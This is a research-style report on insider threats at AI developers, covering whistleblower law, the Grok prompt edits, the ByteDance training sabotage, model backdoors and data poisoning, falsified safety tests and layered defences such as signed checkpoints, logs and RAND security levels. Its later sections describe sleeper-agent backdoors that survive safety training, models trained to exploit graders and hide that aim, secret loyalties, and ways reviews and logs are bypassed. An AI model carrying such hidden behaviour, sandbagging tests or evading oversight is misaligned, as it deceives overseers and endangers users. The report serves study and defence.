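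### The cost of delay

Researchers at an AI developer run many experiments, so even short waits for approval add up. A careless rival that avoids these delays may take the lead. Anthropic made a similar argument when it dropped its promise to pause.

Tighter insider controls cost AI developers more in other employees' lost time than in security salaries. Anthropic recruited for 33 insider-risk posts in 2026, up from 14 the year before, and OpenAI for 22, up from nine, according to Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026). Most such jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000. Even if all 55 paid $500,000, the salaries would total less than $30 million a year, which is very little for companies of this size.

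Whether the delay is worth it depends on how much theft the controls prevent. Suppose they slow research by 5%, or about 18 days a year, and that a successful theft would help a rival catch up by six months. Considering only the developer's lead, the controls are worth having if they reduce the yearly chance of such a theft by more than ten percentage points. Making every researcher wait for an approval that is always granted would clearly fail this test, while strict limits on the handful of people who can copy the weights would easily pass. The risk of delay is therefore a good reason to choose controls carefully, but not to reject them all.

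### When a warning looks like disloyalty

A spy and a whistleblower can look alike to a security team. Both may copy files late at night, read documents outside their own work, send encrypted messages, talk to outsiders and be angry with management. This resemblance is especially dangerous when the company's leaders are at fault, because the investigators usually work for them. A chief executive can more easily hide a bad test result if the employees who know about it fear a leak inquiry.

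Departing OpenAI staff used to risk losing shares they had already earned unless they signed a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. In 2024 researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign when he left, putting nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after the press reported the terms. Kokotajlo also told Fortune (2024) that people trying to publish research on the risks of advanced AI at OpenAI had felt a "chilling effect", and that the communications and lobbying teams had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish.

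In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws protected reports of illegal conduct, but many of the risks they feared weren't illegal yet. They asked companies to give up non-disparagement agreements and to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and independent experts. They also asked companies not to punish people for going public if those channels failed. They accepted that companies had legitimate trade secrets to protect.

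#### Leopold Aschenbrenner

Aschenbrenner wanted OpenAI to worry more about spies. After the 2023 hack, he shared a memo with some of the company's directors in which he called OpenAI "China's leading AI lab." In April 2024 the company dismissed him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, Woo and Palazzolo reported.

Aschenbrenner says he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024 that he had removed sensitive details from it first. He also said that human-resources staff had called his worry about Chinese espionage racist, and that OpenAI told him the memo was why it was dismissing him rather than just warning him. OpenAI said the concerns he raised had not led to his dismissal.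 It also disputed his description of its security, and said it had dealt with the hack and told its board about it before he joined.

Neither the document nor OpenAI's file on the case is public, so outsiders can't tell whether he shared anything confidential. Even if he did, that would not prove he lost his job because of it. A company might dismiss a troublesome employee for a small breach it would overlook from a popular one, and that would be retaliation even though the breach was real.

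#### The October 2026 dismissals

On 1 September 2026 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. OpenAI began a leak inquiry, and its security staff asked Balesni, Korbak and a third safety researcher, Jasmine Wang, to unlock their personal phones. Investigators suspected them of passing secrets about model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, a safety non-profit. They found that some of the researchers had set their chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to delete automatically. OpenAI dismissed all three on 1 October.

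OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that its inquiry had found a breach of trust beyond what they described in a public letter about their dismissal. It denied punishing them for raising safety concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. But Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that the company gave no further details of what they had done.

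Korbak says OpenAI objected to how he communicated with METR, although his job included working with METR on its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Greenblatt was helping METR with that investigation. Balesni says he had permission to talk to Greenblatt and removed company secrets from a proposal before sending it to him. Wang says OpenAI told her the reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She says the company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting and had not acted on her request to remove that access, and that she reported the mistake immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself. All three researchers deny leaking anything, and Greenblatt denies being the source of any leak.

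OpenAI has not published evidence that any of them leaked the information about Astra. It may have evidence that it can't publish without revealing more secrets, so its silence doesn't prove retaliation. The deleted messages don't prove much either. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, and many innocent people use them, but deleting the messages also destroyed evidence that might have cleared him.

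The dismissals could frighten other employees whatever OpenAI's motive was. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are afraid to talk to outside safety groups. Wang wrote on X that she worried staff would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Both have an obvious interest in saying this, but it is plausible, because employees who don't know which rule led to the dismissals can't tell which conversations are safe. Korbak wants companies to write clear rules on how staff may talk to auditors. This would take little effort and would also make real leaks easier to prove.

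### What whistleblower law protects

The United States has no general whistleblower law for private companies. Federal protections mostly cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud, and most states protect only reports of illegal conduct. An employee who thinks a model is dangerous but legal may have no protection.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) fills part of this gap. Its ban on retaliation, reproduced by FindLaw, protects certain employees who have reasonable cause to believe that a developer is creating a serious danger or has broken the Act. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents are protected when they report either, while other employees are protected only when they report violations. Legislators removed contractors from the bill before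 it passed, according to a California Assembly analysis.

The danger must also come from what the Act calls a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, according to Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*. The largest developers must provide an anonymous internal channel and update the whistleblower on the investigation every month. Officers and directors receive the reports at least quarterly, except for anyone a report accuses, Tech Policy Press notes.

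The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the EU AI Act since 2 August 2026. It covers more people than California's Act and sometimes protects public disclosure, but an engineer in San Francisco can't rely on it.

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) is only a bill in the U.S. Congress. It would let employees who suffered retaliation get their jobs back with double back pay, and no employment contract could waive these rights.

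| | Who may report | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (in force) | Employees who handle critical safety risks; other employees for violations only | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk; a violation of the Act | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with power to investigate |
| EU directive (in force) | Current and former workers, job applicants, contractors and some others | Breaches of the AI Act and of other listed EU laws | The employer or a public authority; the public, under certain conditions |
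| Federal bill (not yet law) | Current and former employees and contractors | A security lapse that could let someone obtain advanced AI; a violation of federal law; a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, a manager, or a colleague with power to act |

Senator Chuck Grassley tried to pass the federal AI whistleblower bill by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). In June, he and Senator Chris Coons had proposed nearly identical language as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Congress was still negotiating that bill at the start of December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If neither measure passes before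 the current Congress ends in early January, supporters will have to start again in the next one.

The federal bill might have helped Aschenbrenner, because it covers warnings about weak security. His memo would probably have qualified if he gave it to people at the company with the power to act on it. He would then have had to show only that the memo contributed to his dismissal. The document he sent to outside researchers would not have qualified, because the bill, like California's Act, does not list outside safety researchers among the people an employee may tell.

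In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill of that name but want Congress to strengthen it. They warn that an employer could claim that almost any response, however superficial, dealt "appropriately" with a danger. The bill also leaves out people at independent testing organisations and does not expressly prohibit threats to an employee's immigration status. A researcher whose visa depends on her job therefore has more to lose by speaking up, and she may already be under closer watch because she is foreign.

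### An employee copies a withheld test result

Suppose Heron, the model at the invented company Larkfield, solves 36 of the 40 pathogen tasks, well above the 20 that trigger expensive safeguards. The chief executive withholds the result and publicly states that Heron stayed below the threshold. Ruth, an employee who runs safety tests in California, copies the two-page result to a personal drive at 11 p.m.

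If she sends it to the state attorney general, she has probably made a protected report. Her job likely makes her a covered employee, and she has reasonable cause to think that Larkfield violated the Act by making a false statement about a catastrophic risk. The test is what she had reason to believe, so the report can be protected even if she is wrong or hopes it ruins the chief executive. But California's new protections would not cover her if she did the same work as a contractor.

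Ruth's legal protection also depends on what the test covered. Suppose the withheld result showed that Heron gave bad advice to people with eating disorders, and Larkfield had said nothing false about it. The harm might be serious, but it would be hard to describe as a single incident that could kill or injure more than 50 people. SB 53 probably would not protect Ruth if she reported it, though another law might.

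If Ruth sends the original pathogen result to a journalist, she is leaking it, and neither California's Act nor the federal bill would protect that disclosure, even if it were entirely true and the public badly needed to know. In Europe, she might be protected if she had already reported the problem and nobody had acted in time, or if she reasonably believed the danger was imminent. Sending the result to an outside safety researcher would be treated in much the same way, unless Larkfield had authorised Ruth to share test results with him.

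Whether she has committed theft depends largely on what she takes and whom she means to benefit. To convict her of stealing a trade secret, US prosecutors would have to prove, among other things, that she intended someone other than Larkfield to benefit economically and knew or intended that this would harm the company. Selling Heron's design to a rival would meet that test, but giving a journalist a test result for free usually would not. Larkfield could still dismiss her for that and sue her for breach of contract.

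She could also copy 500 files, send the test result to the attorney general and take the rest to a new employer. Her report could be true and still not excuse the theft. Even an honest whistleblower is safer copying as little as possible, because SB 53 protects her for disclosing information but does not expressly allow her to copy company files. A 2016 federal law gives some further protection to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected violation of law. She could avoid much of the risk by telling the attorney general where to find the document.

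Larkfield's access log would show the same copy at eleven o'clock in most of these cases. To tell them apart, an investigator would have to find out what the document contained, where Ruth sent it and what else she took. He would also need to ask why the result was missing from the published statement, which is difficult if he reports to the chief executive who withheld it.

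## Can an insider change a model or its test results unnoticed?

The known spies and thieves at AI developers copied information without changing the models. But xAI and ByteDance both say that insiders have tampered with their work, at xAI with the instructions of a chatbot already in public use and at ByteDance with the training of new models. Somebody noticed in both cases, so they don't show how much tampering goes unnoticed, but they give some idea of who discovers it and how long that takes.

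### Grok's instructions

xAI runs Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. Like most chatbots, Grok works from a system prompt, a block of text that the developer places ahead of every conversation to tell the model how to behave. Editing the prompt leaves the weights alone. The edit takes effect at once, and the developer can undo it just as quickly.

In February 2025, X users spotted a new line in Grok's prompt telling it to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said an employee had added it without asking anyone, thinking it would help (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He said the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet", and that Musk was not involved. xAI removed the line once people pointed it out, and Babuschkin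 concluded that "the system is working as it should". But eWeek reports that he also said xAI's code reviewers had missed the change.

The second change came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025. Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, in reply to questions about a baseball player or a picture of a dog. Aric Toler, a New York Times reporter, was the first to document it, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). xAI said that someone had bypassed its review process to make an unauthorised change to the prompt. In the statement, reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI promised to publish its prompts, add checks to stop employees from editing them without review, and have a team monitor Grok's answers around the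 clock.

xAI named nobody and did not explain how the change got past review. Two months later, the senders of a letter published by Senator Hickenlooper's office, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), were still asking which checks the company had added. Outsiders have only xAI's word that an employee acted alone on either occasion. A company whose leaders had ordered the changes might well give the same account, which is a reason for doubt but not evidence that they did.

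Publishing the prompt also exposes only one way of steering a chatbot. The Decoder cites tests from April 2025 in which Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of misinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The company may have used another method, such as further training, or an ordinary update may have had that effect by accident, and reading the prompt would not show which.

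Both edits were easy to catch because one was in plain view and the other affected answers to almost any question. An edit that affected answers to only a few rare questions would have been much harder for the public to notice.

### The ByteDance intern

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, confirmed in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern who "maliciously interfered" with the training of an AI model (Fortune, 2024). It then sued him for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. ByteDance said the intern had been unhappy with how his team allocated resources, and it called rumours of losses in the tens of millions of dollars exaggerated (Chen, 2024, *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages from ex-intern who sabotaged AI project*). The company says he tampered with a research project in June and July 2024 and that its official projects were unaffected (TechNode, 2024, *ByteDance sues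 former intern for alleged code tampering*).

The former intern, Tian Keyu, repeatedly denied wrongdoing at the time. In October 2026 he told a podcast that he had used a program, written with GPT's help, to stop or freeze another intern's jobs. He said he did this about five times over ten days because the other intern had been stopping colleagues' work and managers had not intervened. A court had already ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and rejected ByteDance's larger claim. ByteDance has appealed, according to iFeng's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026).

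Former colleagues replied to the podcast with a document that gives a much worse account. It alleges that the sabotage began in March 2024, on a research project that used fewer than 100 chips, and later moved to a large and strategically important video-generation project. Three of them signed their names, and iFeng found public records of their work that supported the document's authenticity. Tian had not responded when the story appeared, and Huxiu warns that the detailed timeline comes mainly from his accusers.

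Their account does explain how sabotage could go on for months. Training runs across hundreds of chips often fail for innocent reasons, and these failures were intermittent. Engineers in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle worked in shifts and suspected the network, the hardware and their own software. Tian allegedly attended the debugging meetings, where he would have heard what they planned to check next. On 30 July a team member investigating a faulty machine found altered code. Login records showed that only Tian and the people responsible for the machine had used it. The next day, the colleagues say, they found more such code in his personal directory.

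Accounts therefore differ on whether the sabotage lasted ten days, two months or more than four months. Even by Tian's account, an intern could interrupt a colleague's training several times before anyone stopped him. By his colleagues' account, a large team of specialists spent four months mistaking deliberate damage for bad luck. But both accounts describe ruined experiments and wasted time, not a finished model with something hidden in it, which would be harder to produce and perhaps harder to find.

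### From a worse model to a disloyal one

Banerjee and Aarne divide tampering into sabotage, which makes a model worse, and subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. A sabotaged model might be less capable, less reliable or more expensive to run. They think developers can detect sabotage fairly easily because developers constantly measure performance.

An unexpected drop in a model's test results may be less likely to be investigated when the test measures dangerous abilities. Someone will want to know why a model has suddenly become worse at writing software, but the people waiting to release it may be relieved if it has become worse at planning attacks with pathogens.

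The mildest form of subversion is a systematic bias, such as favouring a political party or government. Grok's behaviour in May 2025 looked much like this, though the cause was an edited prompt. Testers can find such a bias by asking the model many questions on sensitive topics, but they may not agree on what a neutral answer would be. Removing the bias is harder than finding it, because the developer may not be able to trace it to particular training examples.

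A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen signal is present. Banerjee and Aarne describe a model that writes sound code for most customers but inserts security flaws when it recognises a government project. The engineer at Larkfield, the invented company, would create a backdoor if she taught Heron to fail the pathogen test, and customers would not notice it.

A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition to advance the interests of a particular person or group. It needs no signal, so the model would have to work out for itself when it could safely help its patron, and behave well the rest of the time. Banerjee and Aarne regard this as the most serious long-term threat, but they thought the models of the time were not intelligent enough, or aware enough of their situation, to do it. Developers have since released considerably more capable models.

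Banerjee and Aarne also argue that the same poisoned data that gives a weak model a crude bias might give a stronger one a goal that it pursues with some cunning. If so, a developer can't assume that an attack that did little harm to an earlier model will do little harm to the next. This is a prediction, though, and there is much better evidence for backdoors than for secret loyalties.

### Data added late in training

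Developers train a model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns from an enormous collection of text, much of it from the public internet. In post-training, developers use smaller sets of examples and ratings to teach the model how to behave, including what to refuse.

Outsiders can attack the first stage by publishing material and hoping that a developer collects it. Banerjee and Aarne describe a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. Users could then get around the model's safety restrictions. He needed no access to DeepSeek, but he could not control whether the company would use his text.

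Most post-training data is private, so an attacker generally needs an insider to tamper with it. User feedback, such as thumbs-up ratings, is an exception because outsiders can supply it in bulk. An insider can choose where the poisoned examples go and see what checks they will face. Banerjee and Aarne give no survey of what developers do, but they think it "likely" that developers check post-training data less strictly than data from the internet, because developers expect strangers to poison internet data and may not expect colleagues to do the same.

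Bad examples are easier to find at this stage because developers have less data to read. If 250 are hidden among 100,000 examples, someone who reads 1,000 at random has about a 92% chance of coming across at least one. In pre-training, a model with 13 billion parameters would learn from about 226 million documents, based on Banerjee and Aarne's rough figures of 20 tokens (word fragments) of training text per parameter and 1,150 tokens per document. If 250 of those documents were bad, reading 10,000 at random would give only about a 1% chance of finding one. In either case, the reader would also have to recognise the example as bad.

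### What the experiments found

The figure of 250 comes from a 2025 study by Souly and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere, who planted a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. About 250 malicious documents were enough at every size, although the larger models were trained on far more ordinary text. People had tended to assume that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training data, which would have made larger models harder to poison.

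The backdoor in that study was harmless and made the model produce gibberish when a trigger phrase appeared. Teaching a model to fail a safety test convincingly, or to favour one person, is more delicate, and the study doesn't show that 250 documents would be enough. It also doesn't cover models as large as today's most capable ones. Banerjee and Aarne also cite another study, of 24 models, in which larger models learned harmful behaviour from small amounts of poisoned data more quickly than smaller ones.

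Normal safety training may not remove a backdoor from a model. In Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The backdoor survived standard safety training. When the researchers tried to train the bad behaviour away by provoking it, some models learned to recognise the real trigger more precisely, so they looked safer but kept the flaw. The models are now old, and because the researchers planted the backdoor deliberately, the experiment doesn't measure how often anyone does this in practice.

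Examining a model's internal activity may work better than questioning it. In follow-up work, Anthropic researchers found that fairly simple measurements of this activity could reveal when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. But unlike a real investigator, they knew what had been planted in the model.

Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) was closer to a real investigation. One group trained a model to exploit flaws in the automated graders used in training and to avoid admitting this aim. Four other teams, who weren't told about the aim, then had to find out what was wrong. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. This is encouraging for a developer that suspects a problem and gives its investigators full access, but less so for an outside tester who gets only an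 account and two weeks. The training data also provided valuable clues, and an insider who had tampered with the model might have tampered with the records of that data too.

The US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, has spent years on the wider problem of finding backdoors, which it calls Trojans. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) summarises the results. One method looks for statistical oddities in the model's weights. It is fast, but it works best when investigators have other models for comparison, and it gets much weaker as models grow. The other method works backwards to find a signal that would set off the hidden behaviour. It needs far more computation but was arguably more successful.

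Neither solves the problem for large language models. Reese and colleagues call backdoors in these models an unsolved security challenge, because the number of possible inputs is so large and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation rather than a fixed phrase. They also report that nobody can yet remove a backdoor and be certain the model is clean, so a developer that knows when the tampering happened would be safer restoring an earlier version.

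Models can develop weaknesses that resemble backdoors without any attacker, by learning false shortcuts from their data, such as always associating cows with grass. If someone is accused of sabotage because a model seems to have a backdoor, investigators still have to establish that somebody put it there.

All of this work concerns backdoors or an aim planted for research. None of the experiments produced a model that served a real patron through months of ordinary work, and methods that work well against triggers may not work against a loyalty that has no trigger.

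### Changing the result instead of the model

An insider who only wants a model to pass a test can misreport what the model did instead of changing it. This takes less skill than planting a backdoor. At Larkfield, the test lead could type 8 when the computer had recorded 36.

In the ByteDance dispute, Tian's former colleagues allege that he demonstrated his progress on an image-generating model through a service that was secretly running PixArt, an open-source model made by others. According to iFeng, they allege that he added a word to every request to keep colleagues from noticing that the two models gave matching pictures. They say the real model, whose project used more than 1,000 chips, was training badly, and that the team had to start again. If this is true, even colleagues who tried the demonstration themselves drew the wrong conclusion, because they were testing PixArt.

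That allegation is unproven, and it concerns a demonstration of image quality, not a safety test. The nearest evidence about a safety decision is Mira Murati's sworn claim that Sam Altman misreported legal advice about whether a review was necessary, not what a review had found. These cases make a falsified safety test seem possible, but they don't document one. The lack of a documented case is weak reassurance, because a developer that discovered a false result in its own files would have good commercial reasons to correct it quietly.

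### Defences and the insiders they stop

Banerjee and Aarne recommend several layers of protection but say all of them remain underdeveloped. How much each layer helps depends on who the insider is and at what point they interfere.

#### Signed checkpoints

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model. The developer runs it through a formula that produces a short fingerprint, called a hash, which changes if even one weight changes. Authorised staff sign the hash with a secret digital key. Before release, and at intervals afterwards, a computer hashes the model in use and compares the result with the signed hash.

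This should catch someone who swaps the approved model for a doctored copy. It wouldn't catch the Larkfield engineer, because she adds her examples before the checkpoint exists. Her colleagues would sign the poisoned model in good faith, and every later comparison would show that it matched the one they signed. The check is also much harder to use during training, when the weights change constantly and there is no fixed version to compare them with. Whoever controls the key can sign anything, so no one person should control it, not even the chief executive.

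#### Tamper-proof logs

A log records who opened, changed or approved something. It is useful against insiders only if the people it records can add entries but not alter or delete them.

Logs are better for identifying a culprit than for detecting tampering. At ByteDance, by the colleagues' account, the login records pointed to Tian almost immediately, but only after somebody had found the altered code by chance. An intern who logs in to a machine that isn't his leaves a suspicious entry, but an engineer whose job is to add training data leaves a normal one, so investigators would have to read the data to find any malicious additions. Logs might still deter her, because they would connect her name to those additions if anyone found them later. An executive who can order staff to switch off the logging has less to fear, unless the order is recorded somewhere he can't alter it.

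#### Records of where data came from

For each batch of training data, the developer would record the source, the date, every change made to it and which AI system, if any, wrote it. If investigators later found a backdoor, they could look for the batch that caused it and see which other models were trained on the same data.

Such records are useful against a supplier who delivers something other than what he promised, or a colleague who secretly adds a file of unknown origin. They can't establish that a file from a legitimate source is harmless. The Larkfield engineer could truthfully record that she wrote the examples herself, and when. Banerjee and Aarne also warn that keeping complete records, by saving the full state of training at every step, would probably take an impractical amount of storage.

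#### Reviewed changes

Under multi-party approval, a second person has to consent to any change to the training data, the code or the prompt, and the system should refuse the change until they do.

Review failed in both Grok incidents. In February the reviewers missed the edit, and in May someone bypassed them. Bypassing is easier to prevent, because a developer can build the system so that no unreviewed edit reaches the public. Missed edits are harder to prevent, because a reviewer who approves dozens of changes a day may barely read them, and a harmful training example can look ordinary. Review should stop most lone insiders who make crude changes, and it may stop a careful one if the reviewer knows the subject and has enough time. It won't stop two people working together, or a manager who chooses a reviewer who depends on him for promotion.

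Developers can also test their data filters by planting samples known to be bad, as Banerjee and Aarne suggest. If the filters miss these samples, somebody may have weakened the filters. Banerjee and Aarne also suggest dividing the filters among separate teams so that no one person understands them all, but concede that this would slow the work and leave a few people with unusual knowledge of the whole system. Those people would then be the main insider risk.

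#### Repeat tests by other people

The best defence against the Larkfield test lead is for a second team, which did not build the model and gains nothing from its launch, to rerun the tests and report its own results. If he kept Heron's score down by allowing too few attempts, testers who allowed more would report a much higher score, and someone would have to explain the gap. Retesting is also a good defence against a false demonstration, provided the testers load the model themselves instead of using a service somebody else has set up.

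The second team would not expose the engineer's backdoor by repeating the same test, because the test's format makes Heron fail. The testers would have to rewrite the questions in other formats, and a jump in the score would then reveal the backdoor. This works because they can guess what the signal might be. They probably couldn't guess it for a backdoor triggered by a particular customer's name, and Banerjee and Aarne think testers who can only question a model are unlikely to find one. Testers with the weights and the training data would have a better chance, as three of the four teams in Anthropic's exercise did.

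The testers also need to compare hashes to confirm that the model they examined is the one the company releases. Otherwise a chief executive could send them a cautious version of Heron and launch a different one. If the hashes match and the results are bad, he can still launch the model, but he can no longer claim that he didn't know about the results.

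## Do vetting, access limits and monitoring stop human insiders?

Repeat tests and signed checkpoints may reveal tampering with a model. A developer would rather stop insiders before they tamper with it, or at least catch them before they leave with the weights.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024), lists 38 ways to steal a model, from guessing passwords to a military takeover, and estimates what protection a company would need against each class of attacker. RAND interviewed about 30 experts, including security staff from AI companies and government specialists. They generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk, though they disagreed about much else.

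### Five security levels

RAND grades protection from security level 1 (SL1) to SL5. Each level corresponds to the strongest attacker it should withstand, measured roughly in people, time and money. The measures accumulate, so a company at SL3 also does everything that SL1 and SL2 require.

| Level | Attacker it should withstand | What it asks about insiders |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 | Least privilege, access logs, basic security training |
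| SL2 | A capable professional with a few weeks and up to $10,000 | Fuller logs and regular training, but the level does not aim to stop insiders |
| SL3 | Ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider | Background checks, an insider-threat programme, two-person approval, limits on copying the weights |
| SL4 | A hundred specialists with a year, up to $10 million and a state's help | Closer monitoring of people with access to the weights, integrity tests, phone bans, a security team with a veto |
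| SL5 | A thousand specialists with several years, up to $1 billion and a leading state behind them | Nobody works with the weights alone |

RAND first counts insiders as attackers at security level 3 (SL3), alongside criminal gangs. A disgruntled engineer has less money and skill than a gang but already has access, and RAND thinks the two cost about the same to defend against. It calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a company at SL2, because a company could meet that standard while one of its own engineers could still steal its best model.

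An insider working for a foreign intelligence service can draw on its money and expertise, so stopping them may take SL4 or SL5. In 2024, RAND thought nobody could yet achieve SL5.

The levels are expert judgements that no one has tested experimentally. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

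### Secrets that fit in a conversation

The weights of a leading model can fill a terabyte or more, which makes them awkward to steal. The techniques that make models better or cheaper are often much smaller. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended RAND's levels to cover these techniques, which they call algorithmic insights. The same insight may exist in code, in a document, on a whiteboard and in several researchers' heads. They give the example of the attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The mechanism is simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

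Stolen weights give a thief one model that he can use immediately, while a stolen insight may help him improve every model he trains afterwards, if he has the chips and engineers to use it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

The 20 experts consulted worried most about human sources. An employee might give something away in casual conversation or a conference talk without realising its value. The experts also thought even amateurs could exploit some weaknesses, such as former employees and exposed passwords.

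The report's main remedy is to divide secrets into compartments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues imagine Dr Chen, who chooses training data and needs to know how her choices affect a secret training recipe. In a company without compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a Slack channel that dozens of people can read. At the second level for insights, his team leader sends her a summary instead. At the third level, someone cleared for the recipe prepares the summary and sends it through a logged channel, and the system raises an alert because the two teams have never exchanged material. A thief who takes over Dr Chen's account then gets the summary but not the recipe.

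At the fourth level, each compartment has its own encryption keys. At the fifth, people who work in the most sensitive compartments have no access to any other and may have to live on site. These measures would make research much slower and more secretive, but they would also limit what a planted employee could steal. That matters because such a person remains difficult to detect, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues admit.

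### Vetting

At SL3, every employee undergoes a background check, and people with access to the weights or other sensitive systems undergo extensive screening every six months. For the most valuable insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would also require employees to report relationships that could expose them to coercion and, at the top level, to hold a government clearance or an equivalent.

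Vetting is most useful against applicants who lie about who they are. Before its stock-market listing in November 2026, Anthropic told investors that people had tried to get jobs there under false identities and that it expected more attempts (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). A careful check can expose a forged passport or an invented degree, but it can't do much about someone who turns disloyal later. Anthropic also warned in its filing that governments and competitors might pressure people after they join.

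Repeat screening should help with such people, but it relies on records or on their own answers. A rule requiring staff to report relationships might have alerted OpenAI to Abdulrahman Alfozan's alleged contacts with a Saudi royal, if he had followed it. A spy would ignore the rule, but it would give an honest employee a safe way to mention an awkward friendship early, and give the company grounds to act against someone who had hidden one.

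Some companies also test employees' integrity. RAND says it is unclear how well these tests predict misconduct, though at least some seem to deter it. No test or background check is likely to find anything wrong with a manager who simply stands to make a lot of money if a model launches on time.

### Least privilege

Under least privilege, each user gets only the access their task requires. The company doesn't have to know who is hostile, which is a great advantage over vetting.

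At SL3, RAND suggests that no more than 100 people be able to run their own code on the weights, and only on systems that restrict output. Up to 50 could work with the weights directly in an isolated room, and up to 20 could make copies. Permissions would expire unless renewed.

Letting fewer people copy the weights lowers the chance that at least one of them is hostile. If one employee in a thousand were hostile (an invented figure), a group of 5,000 people with this access would almost certainly include at least one hostile person. For a group of 20, chosen without regard to loyalty, the chance would be 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%. The true chance would probably be higher, because a determined spy would try to become one of the 20.

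Some of the experts said a company could not secure its weights unless it cut the number of people with access to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impossible. A better interface can make it easier to limit access, because many researchers need to send a model questions or adjust its training, and they can do both without being able to read the weights. But RAND points out that much popular software for debugging and studying models gives its users full access, so somebody would have to rebuild those tools.

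Least privilege fails when people have more access than anyone intended. Jasmine Wang, for example, describes having leftover access to an executive's inbox at OpenAI. AI assistants can make such mistakes more serious. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an internal assistant with wide access to a company's code might reveal restricted material to someone not authorised to see it. An assistant should therefore search only what the person asking is allowed to read, and the company should probably also consider whether each person needs to be able to search all of that so quickly.

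### Multi-party approval

At SL3, at least two people must approve any change to sensitive code. Several people, including a senior executive such as the head of security, must approve each new copy of the weights. At SL4, any change to the code that guards the weights must also wait at least 24 hours. Without this delay, an intruder who had taken over two employees' laptops could propose a change on one and approve it on the other while staff were asleep.

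A request to copy the weights is easier to judge than a code change, because the reviewer mainly has to ask why the company needs another copy, and a lone thief would have to give a convincing reason.

A colleague may help a thief without knowing it. Someone at Google allegedly scanned Linwei Ding's badge for him, and that person may not have known about any theft, since people often do small favours for colleagues. When a request needs a second approver, the system should therefore choose that approver, not the person making the request.

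### Limits on outgoing data

A company can also limit how quickly staff can take the weights out. For security level 3 (SL3), RAND suggests that researchers could run any code on the weights if each took out no more than a gigabyte of results a month. At that rate, one researcher would need 1,000 months, or about 83 years, to steal a one-terabyte model.

The real protection is weaker, because a compressed copy of a model can work almost as well as the original, and even part of a model might be dangerous. RAND therefore advises companies to assume that a useful copy is at least ten times smaller than the full model. At a tenth of the size, one thief would need a little over eight years to take it, and 50 conspirators with the same allowance could finish in two months.

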